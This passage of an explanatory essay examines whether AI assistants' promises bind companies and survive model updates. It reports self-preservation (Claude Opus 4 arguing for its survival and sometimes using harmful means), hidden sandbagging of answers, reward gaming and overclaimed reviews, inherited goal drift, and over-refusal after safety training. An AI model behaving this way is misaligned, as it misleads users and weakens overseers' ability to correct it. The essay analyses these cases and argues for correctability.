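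Users may need different legal grounds for different broken promises, because a misrepresentation is normally a false statement about how things are now. If an assistant with no scheduler offers to check fares for a traveller every Friday, it arguably misstates what it can do, so she may have a claim for misrepresentation. If the assistant has a scheduler but fails in the sixth week, nothing it told her was false at the time, and she would probably need to show that the promise was part of a contract.

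### Rulings since then

Aesthetify's case reached the Higher Regional Court of Hamm because the company fixed its chatbot but refused to sign a formal undertaking. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the website text behind it was correct, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. In May 2026 the court rejected all three arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical means the company used to talk to customers, and took the ease of the repair as proof that the company controlled it. The judges thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted such answers.

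The court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repeat. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, but the order is against the company. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 and could be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The judges did not decide whether a user who provokes a false answer with leading questions could rely on that answer.

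A Munich court also held Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The order was a temporary injunction, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, and it concerned false claims about two publishers rather than a promise to a user.

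As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable US ruling. In *Smith v. Substack*, a federal magistrate judge in California rejected a claim over a support chatbot's assurances, but according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024), the ruling leaves room for such claims in cases with different facts. Katie Hass, director of Utah's consumer protection division, told KSL in *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" would be no excuse for a deceptive practice.

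### When an agent's words bind a business

In the United States, two statutes let software make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) allows this even if no human reviewed what the program did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. English courts ask what a reasonable person would think the business had agreed to. In the EU, national law mostly governs these questions.

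A business does not have to honour every offer its chatbot makes. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a British firm whose chat assistant invented an 80% discount, which a customer then used to order more than £8,000 of goods. If that customer knew the discount was a mistake, an English court could find there was no contract. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle. A customer who thought that price plausible would have a better case, so a business would find it harder to avoid a contract over a smaller error.

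A shop assistant can commit a shop to a promise without its permission if the shop has led customers to reasonably believe that the assistant may speak for it. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply such established principles to chatbots. Under agency law, an agent has to be a person, and the standard American restatement of that law treats programs as tools of whoever uses them. The business is often still bound by what its chatbot says, because the words then count as the business's own.

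The difference matters more when a customer sues for negligence. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UK taskforce concluded that this rule can't apply to an AI tool, because the rule requires another person to be liable. So the customer usually has to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in how it tested the agent. An exception is a duty that a company can't hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely.

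According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is responsible under consumer law for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. Aesthetify lost under the German version of a similar EU rule against misleading consumers.

| Law | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
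|---|---|---|
| US: UETA and E-SIGN | Let programs form contracts | In force, with UETA adopted in every state but New York |
| California: AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Forbids traders to mislead consumers | In force through national laws |
| EU: revised Product Liability Directive | Covers software that causes injury, property damage or loss of data | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
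| EU: AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault easier to prove | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| UK: Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Requires reasonable care and skill in services, and can turn a trader's statements into contract terms | In force |
| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Consumer powers in force since April 2025 |

The revised EU product rules won't help with a missed fare, because they don't cover purely financial loss.

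These rules can also bind the traveller. If she authorises her assistant to deal with hotels and it books a non-refundable room, the hotel may be able to hold her to the booking.

### A promise from the user's own assistant

Air Canada's chatbot spoke to a customer on the company's behalf, about the company's own services. A general-purpose assistant talks to its user about any subject, and courts may treat its provider more leniently. In one case, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong location for a campus. When he objected, the chatbot said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

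CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains the court's decision, which nobody appealed. The chatbot couldn't make a binding declaration itself, and nothing suggested that the provider had used it to convey an intention to pay. The user couldn't reasonably rely on the chatbot's statement because these systems are so unpredictable. The provider wasn't at fault because it had displayed clear warnings and taken the industry's usual measures for accuracy.

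The ruling is a poor guide to the Friday fare check because paying 100,000 yuan was no part of the chatbot's service, whereas providers advertise and charge for scheduled checks. The user in that case had also suffered no real loss. *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, in the Daily Journal, describes a pending claim that falls somewhere between the two. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT "signed" contracts with her to tell the truth and keep her information confidential, and told her that its electronic signature was binding under E-SIGN. The hard part of her case is whether the signature is attributable to OpenAI, which that Act doesn't settle.

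The provider's terms of service usually matter more than anything the assistant wrote. OpenAI's terms for American consumers in late 2024 offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was more. A user who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of a $400 loss. The terms also sent most disputes to arbitration and ruled out class actions, which made small claims even less attractive. American courts enforce many such terms, with exceptions such as fraud.

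European consumers have more protection. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a supplier's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. The directive dates from 1993 and its drafters had human agents in mind, so a court would have to decide whether this also covers software.

In Britain, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to sign up or when making a later decision about the service. A traveller who stops watching fares because her paid AI assistant said it would watch them could argue that she made such a later decision. The company would reply that any qualification given on the same occasion also counts, and point to the warning under the chat box that AI can make mistakes. Her argument looks stronger if the assistant confirmed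 a scheduled task than if it only chatted about fares, but English courts haven't yet ruled on the question.

### Hostages

Parties who don't want to depend on courts can arrange in advance for whoever breaks a promise to lose something of value. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to the hostages that rulers once exchanged to secure treaties. His *Credible Commitments* describes a supplier who hesitates to invest in special equipment for a buyer who may cancel. The buyer can reassure the supplier by handing over something it will lose if it cancels. The offer is also evidence that the buyer intends to go through with the purchase, because a buyer who expects to cancel won't want to make it.

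German consumer law works similarly. Once a company has misled consumers, courts presume that it will do so again unless it signs an undertaking with a penalty for any repeat. Aesthetify had apologised for a "regrettable technical oversight" and repaired the chatbot, but it hadn't signed an undertaking, so the court held that the danger of repetition remained. The apology, unlike an undertaking, set no penalty for misleading consumers again.

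Williamson also noted that the holder of a hostage may be tempted to seize it. A hostage is therefore safest when it is valuable to the giver but worth little to the holder. Suppose the travel company deposits €100 with a neutral firm until the traveller's plane leaves, and forfeits it if the assistant rebooks without approval. If the money goes to the traveller, she could approve a change by phone and later deny it. Sending it to a charity removes that temptation but leaves her uncompensated.

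### Two jobs in escrow

Escrow protects both sides by having a third party hold the payment until the work is done. Gatta and colleagues describe a version for AI agents called ERC-8183, which Ethereum developers proposed in February 2026. The client pays into a program on the blockchain, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the program pays the provider or refunds the client.

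Suppose the traveller's assistant hires a booking agent to buy her a seat on a particular flight. She puts €150 in escrow, and the seat costs the agent €130. If she paid in advance instead, the agent could keep the €150 without buying the ticket, and if she agreed to pay afterwards, she could take the ticket and not pay. With escrow, the agent earns its €20 only if it delivers the ticket. The evaluator can be a short program that checks with the airline whether a ticket exists for that flight in her name. That check isn't enough on its own, because an agent that bought a refundable ticket could collect the €150, then cancel the ticket and get its €130 back. Either the agent must be unable to get a refund, or the money should stay in escrow until she boards.

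Now suppose she pays €20 for an agent to compare forty hotels and recommend the one that suits her best. Careful work costs the agent €8 in computing and careless work €1. The evaluator approves 95% of careful reports and a share *a* of careless ones. The agent's expected earnings are

careful: 0.95 × 20 − 8 = €11

careless: 20a − 1

Careful work pays only if the evaluator lets through fewer than 60% of careless reports. If it lets through 80%, careless work is worth €15. This is a realistic worry, given how often agents falsely claimed full reviews in OverclaimBench. Raising the fee above about €47 would make careful work pay even with this evaluator, but no fee is high enough if the evaluator can't tell careful reports from careless ones. If the traveller judges the report herself, she could reject a good recommendation, get her refund and book the hotel anyway.

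It helps to make part of the job checkable. She could require a dated price for each of the forty hotels and have software recheck five at random soon afterwards, before prices are likely to change. An agent that had invented thirty of the prices would pass only about once in 2,600 attempts. Passing establishes that the agent looked at the hotels, but not that it chose well.

### Warranties and insurance

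A warranty is simpler for an ordinary customer. The travel company could promise a €5 credit for any Friday check that doesn't arrive by midnight, whatever the reason. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness or work out what she had lost. If the company's assistant misses one check in 200, the warranty costs the company 2.5 cents per check. A rival whose assistant misses one in ten would pay 50 cents per check. The offer is therefore some evidence of reliability, as long as the company pays without disputing claims.

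Insurance makes it more likely that a company can pay for a large failure. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for claims against businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Other insurers have been moving away from the risk, and since January 2026 standard American policy forms have included optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers are cautious partly because a flaw in a widely used model can produce thousands of claims at once.

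Insurance can also weaken an operator's incentive to be careful, since the insurer pays for the breach. This effect is smaller if the premium depends on the agent's record or on safeguards such as a required confirmation step. An insurer that covers many operators would also see failure rates that no single customer can.

### Small losses, missing proof and cautious companies

Most people won't sue over a missed fare check. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, waited fifteen months for C$812.02. If a missed check costs a traveller €30 and one such loss in a thousand leads to payment, liability adds three cents to the company's expected costs. In the earlier example, the company saved five cents by skipping a month of searches, so liability alone wouldn't deter it.

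Consumer associations and regulators partly make up for this. The Aesthetify case was based on three questions to a chatbot and did not require an injured customer. The CMA can fine a business and may be able to make it compensate those affected. Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) notes that a new British regime for resolving consumer disputes out of court has started. But public bodies have limited staff, and they are more likely to act on an agent that misleads thousands of people than on one that misses a Friday task for one user.

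Proving what caused the harm is a separate difficulty. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, says in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", but the taskforce considers the problem no worse than in other fields. For the missed check, the traveller would have to show that a cheaper fare existed that Friday and that she would have bought it, even though the company holds most of the logs. Courts can respond to that imbalance. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what its bereavement fare would have been, Rivers assumed that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. The traveller's case on the rebooking promise is easier, because the airline's records and her €400 in receipts prove most of it.

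The objection I would expect companies to press hardest is that liability will make agents less useful.

Aesthetify's filter is a small example. Its website had truthfully advertised that some of its other doctors were specialists, but the filter stops the chatbot from telling patients this because it blocks the word "specialist". A travel company facing claims over missed fare checks could likewise stop offering the checks, or have its assistant say only that it will "try to keep an eye on fares".

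Whether that is a loss depends on the agent and the size of the penalty. Suppose a company earns 20 cents from each promised check and pays €5 for each miss. A company that misses one check in 200 will keep making the promise, while a rival that misses one in ten will stop, which is good for travellers. If each miss cost €60, even the reliable company would expect to pay 30 cents per check, and it would stop too. Modest fixed payments therefore suit promises to act. For unapproved purchases, the company can be charged the full cost, because it can prevent nearly all of them with a confirmation gate and still let its assistant promise to ask first.

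## Does a promise survive a model update or further learning?

If the traveller's assistant makes a promise in March about a flight in May, it may have changed by the time it has to keep that promise. The possible changes differ in how easily she would notice them and in who could prevent them.

| Change | Example | Would she notice? | Who could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited memory | "Ask before rebooking" becomes "ask before expensive rebookings" | Only if she rereads the stored memory | She can correct it, and the operator can restrict who edits it |
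| Altered instructions or tools | The operator adds "save customers money wherever possible" | Rarely, although a lost tool may cause a missed check | The operator, or the provider for its own hidden instructions |
| Replacement model | A newer model takes over the Friday checks | Perhaps, if the product names its model or the tone changes | The provider, though the operator can often choose when to switch |
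| Learning in the weights | Training on user feedback makes the model ask less often | Almost never, because the name may stay the same | Whoever trains the model, usually the provider |

### Withdrawn models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the old model had helped with anxiety and depression. OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised to keep GPT-4o, but people had come to rely on it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, brought it back within days and, according to ITPro, said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal.

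On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using the model inside custom assistants until 3 April. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had gained some of the warmth people liked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users started building their own versions.

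Nobody can say for certain whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise, because he didn't define "plenty". But 15 days seems short by the standards OpenAI sets for developers. In *Deprecations*, it promises them at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. The notice ChatGPT's users got was closer to the two weeks OpenAI gives as an example for preview models, which it advises developers not to use for critical work unless they can switch quickly.

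In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired in August 2026, a year after the date in its version name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months by the same measure. Most promises about a single trip will therefore end before the model does, but a promise to remind the traveller when her passport expires in six years will almost certainly outlast it. After the retirement date, any request to the old model returns an error, so the Friday checks will stop if the travel company forgets to switch models.

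In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise that users can keep using them. Claude Opus 3 is an exception, as paying users kept access after its retirement in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Preservation makes it possible to bring a model back, but a model can't keep a promise to check fares while its weights are only in storage.

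### The same model in a different system

A provider can also change an assistant's behaviour without replacing the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, its system card (the document describing the model and its tests) disclosed that the system would silently give worse answers if a classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models. The system could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small set of extra weights.

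Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden mechanism plausibly contradicted this commitment. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the policy and now visibly routes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

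The system card disclosed the policy, but a user wouldn't have known when it applied to her. Forethought points out that a company could target a similar change at one group, or even one person, and reverse it quickly. If the travel company weakened its assistant's rule about asking, but only for customers who rarely complain, the traveller would have little chance of finding out.

Ordinary updates can also be hard to track. OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 but kept its name. A style change probably won't harm a fare check, but a model's name doesn't guarantee that its behaviour has stayed the same.

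### How learning can erase a disposition

A model's habits, such as asking before it rebooks, depend on weights it also uses for other tasks, so training it on a new task can destroy a habit. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because the loss is so sudden and complete.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how further training can break a promise. The model asks before rebooking whenever *a* + *b* is above zero, and both weights start at 1. The provider then trains it to write shorter messages, which works best when *b* is −2, so training moves *b* to that value and leaves *a* at 1. The sum is now −1, so the model stops asking, although none of the training examples mentioned a booking.

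The provider can prevent this by mixing examples of asking into the new training, a method called replay. Training must then find weights that suit both tasks, such as *a* = 3 and *b* = −2.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether further training on harmless tasks makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. On average, compliance with 240 harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

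It rose in every order, but by very different amounts. Llama ended at 19.6% in one order and 52.1% in another, so a provider can't assume an update that was safe last time will be safe after a different update.

The researchers also compared two kinds of replay, adding 500 safety examples to each task. In one, the model learned to reproduce supplied answers, refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones that looked dangerous. In the other, it learned to match the original model's output probabilities. The table gives averages over three of the orders.

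| Training | Mistral: harmful requests met | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests met | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With good answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With the original model's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

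Training on good answers made Mistral much safer than it had ever been, but it then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Training it to match the original model mostly preserved that model's behaviour, including its faults. A travel company could face the same choice when updating its assistant. The first method might produce an assistant that asks permission even to search fares, and the second might produce one that fails to ask when it should, about as often as the old assistant did.

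The methods produced similar scores on the new tasks, so a provider that tested only the model's new skills would miss the damage.

Refusing harmful requests and keeping promises are both trained dispositions to refrain from something, so it would be surprising if only one were fragile. Still, they are different behaviours, and these models are old and small. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several methods for reducing forgetting on three model families. All of the methods preserved safety better than ordinary training, and matching stored outputs worked best.

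### How much do deployed assistants learn?

As of February, most deployed generative AI systems didn't update their weights during use (S&P Global, 2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual arrangement, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it. Safety test results apply to the model users get only if its weights stay fixed after testing.

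AI products that are said to learn usually do so by storing memories, not by changing the model's weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats stored experience as the basis for agents that work over weeks or months. How best to combine memory with weight updates was still a research question in November 2026, when *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) called for studying them jointly. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that weight updates with replay led to less forgetting on an adversarial task than learning from text in the context window, so updating the weights doesn't always cause more forgetting.

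Cursor, which makes programming software, is much further along. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs tests and releases the result. It can do this as often as every five hours. At that pace, a promise made on Monday morning could be followed by 19 new versions of the model by Friday morning.

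Composer also learned unwanted habits. Cursor based part of the reward on the model's edits, and Composer learned to avoid punishment for risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Without a change to the reward, the number of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and made that change.

A travel assistant trained on customers' reactions could easily learn to rebook without asking. Travellers might find "May I rebook you?" annoying and give lower ratings to conversations that contain it. Training would then make the assistant ask everyone less often, including the traveller who had relied on being asked.

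### Drift over a long run

An agent can also drift from its instructions while its weights stay fixed. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains this goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal. For instance, an assistant might keep searching for fares after it has found the one it needs, and never send the report.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions to maximise profit but received messages and news urging it to favour low-emission companies. If the agent invested its whole budget, its drift score was the share it put in the wrong stocks, so $20,000 out of $100,000 scored 0.2. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models' scores stayed at or very near zero.

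The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, although neither had drifted alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. The researchers repeated the test in a simulated emergency room and found that the size of this effect depended heavily on the setting.

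This matters when one model replaces another. If the traveller's old assistant had rebooked hotels without asking, the new one might read that history and treat it as normal practice, even if its instructions include the promise.

### Can a model predict what it will do?

An assistant that says "I will never rebook without asking you" is making a forecast as well as a commitment. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such forecasts in nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would show a given behaviour in different situations, and the researchers compared these predictions with what it did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly,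 and 0 would mean that they didn't track them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general" after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

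The models could partly predict how AI assistants behave, but could predict hardly anything about how they themselves differed from other assistants. Larger models weren't detectably better at this. The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Almost any assistant would promise not to rebook without asking, so the traveller learns little from that promise about her own assistant.

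Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The training improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before training.

Models may know more about themselves on narrower questions. Binder and colleagues earlier trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and took the results as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses similar tasks, such as predicting the second word of the model's next answer. But in those tasks the same model gives the answer moments later, whereas the assistant in March would have to predict the behaviour of a model that its provider may not have finished training.

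So even a sincere promise is weak evidence about what a successor will do. Suppose thorough tests have shown that the current model breaks the rebooking promise in 0.1% of tempting cases. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance a new model takes over before such a case arises, and that the traveller thinks an untested model would break the promise 10% of the time. Her overall risk of a broken promise is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the new model, which hasn't promised her anything.

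### Carrying promises across a change

The simplest remedy is to keep using the same version. OpenAI offers developers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so a travel company can avoid some surprises by choosing one. The company will still have to switch eventually, since that version shuts down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. An unchanged version also keeps its faults, and the memory, instructions and tools around it can still change.

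Notice of a change helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own platform and tells them to test replacement models well before the retirement date. Here the customer is the travel company, and unless it passes the news on, the traveller won't know that her assistant is about to change. The company should also tell her what the change affects. "Your Friday checks will continue, but we can no longer check budget airlines" is much more useful to her than "We've upgraded your assistant".

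A register of open commitments would let the company work this out. Before switching models, it could do the following:

1. List every promise that is still open, from the register and not from the old model's recollection.
2. Check that the new assistant has the tools and schedule to keep each one.
3. Test the new model on situations that would tempt it to break them.
4. Give the new assistant the promises that pass, and tell the people owed the others before the old assistant stops.

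*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift, which is useful when writing the register's entries. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts, and a register can put it back. In binding drift, the model has both the intention and the thing it concerns in context but loses the connection between them. An entry such as "ask before changing it" can lead to binding drift, so the entry should name the flight and the booking reference. Menon and colleagues' results are also a reason to hand over the promises themselves rather than months of conversation that might contain bad habits.

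The tests in step 3 need enough trials to detect rare breaches. A company would need about 300 independent trials without a breach to be 95% confident that the true breach rate in that situation is below 1%. This is manageable for a model that changes once a year, but a model that changes every five hours would need more than 1,400 trials a day for each type of promise. Cursor tests every new version before release, yet it discovered Composer's excessive questions through monitoring, so companies also need to keep monitoring after a change.

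Forethought's remedy covers changes to the system around the model rather than to the model itself. AI companies publish model specifications that describe how their models should behave, and Forethought proposes system specifications that cover everything the user deals with, including classifiers and hidden instructions. Companies would also pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees could then reasonably blow the whistle on a breach. Forethought admits that voluntary pledges give fairly weak protection and expects outsiders will eventually need to verify them. For the traveller, the travel company would also have to publish a system specification, because it writes some of the instructions.

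### Constancy and correction

Training a model to resist any change that would make it break its promises could help those promises survive updates, but it is dangerous because developers need to be able to correct their models. If a model had learned to keep a promise in a harmful way, it would also resist being corrected.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival in fictional scenarios where it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no others. It was trying to preserve itself and its values rather than keep a promise to a customer, but a model that thought it had to stay running because it had promised to check her fare would have another reason to resist.

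Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that hold more firmly to their goals may be less willing to accept correction. In another experiment, they changed an agent's instructions halfway through a run, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it used reasoning, but consistently failed to switch without it. An operator replacing a dangerous instruction would want the new one to take effect at once.

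The traveller needs the Friday check to happen and the booking to stay as it is. A scheduler and a confirmation gate can secure most of that whichever model is running, so she doesn't need a model that resists change. The travel company can take responsibility for the promise and leave its provider free to correct or replace the model. If a correction makes a promise impossible to keep, the assistant should tell her so rather than try to prevent the correction, and the company should offer her a remedy.

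This works less well when the promise is meant to protect the user from the company itself. If the assistant promises never to pass the traveller's medical details to advertisers, and the company later instructs it to do so, a model that accepts every change from its operator will break the promise. The provider can train the model to refuse that instruction openly. Refusing to take part in a harmful act is very different from sabotaging an update or evading shutdown. But the company could then switch to a model that doesn't refuse, so the traveller also needs a law or contract that binds the company, or an assistant that never stores the details.
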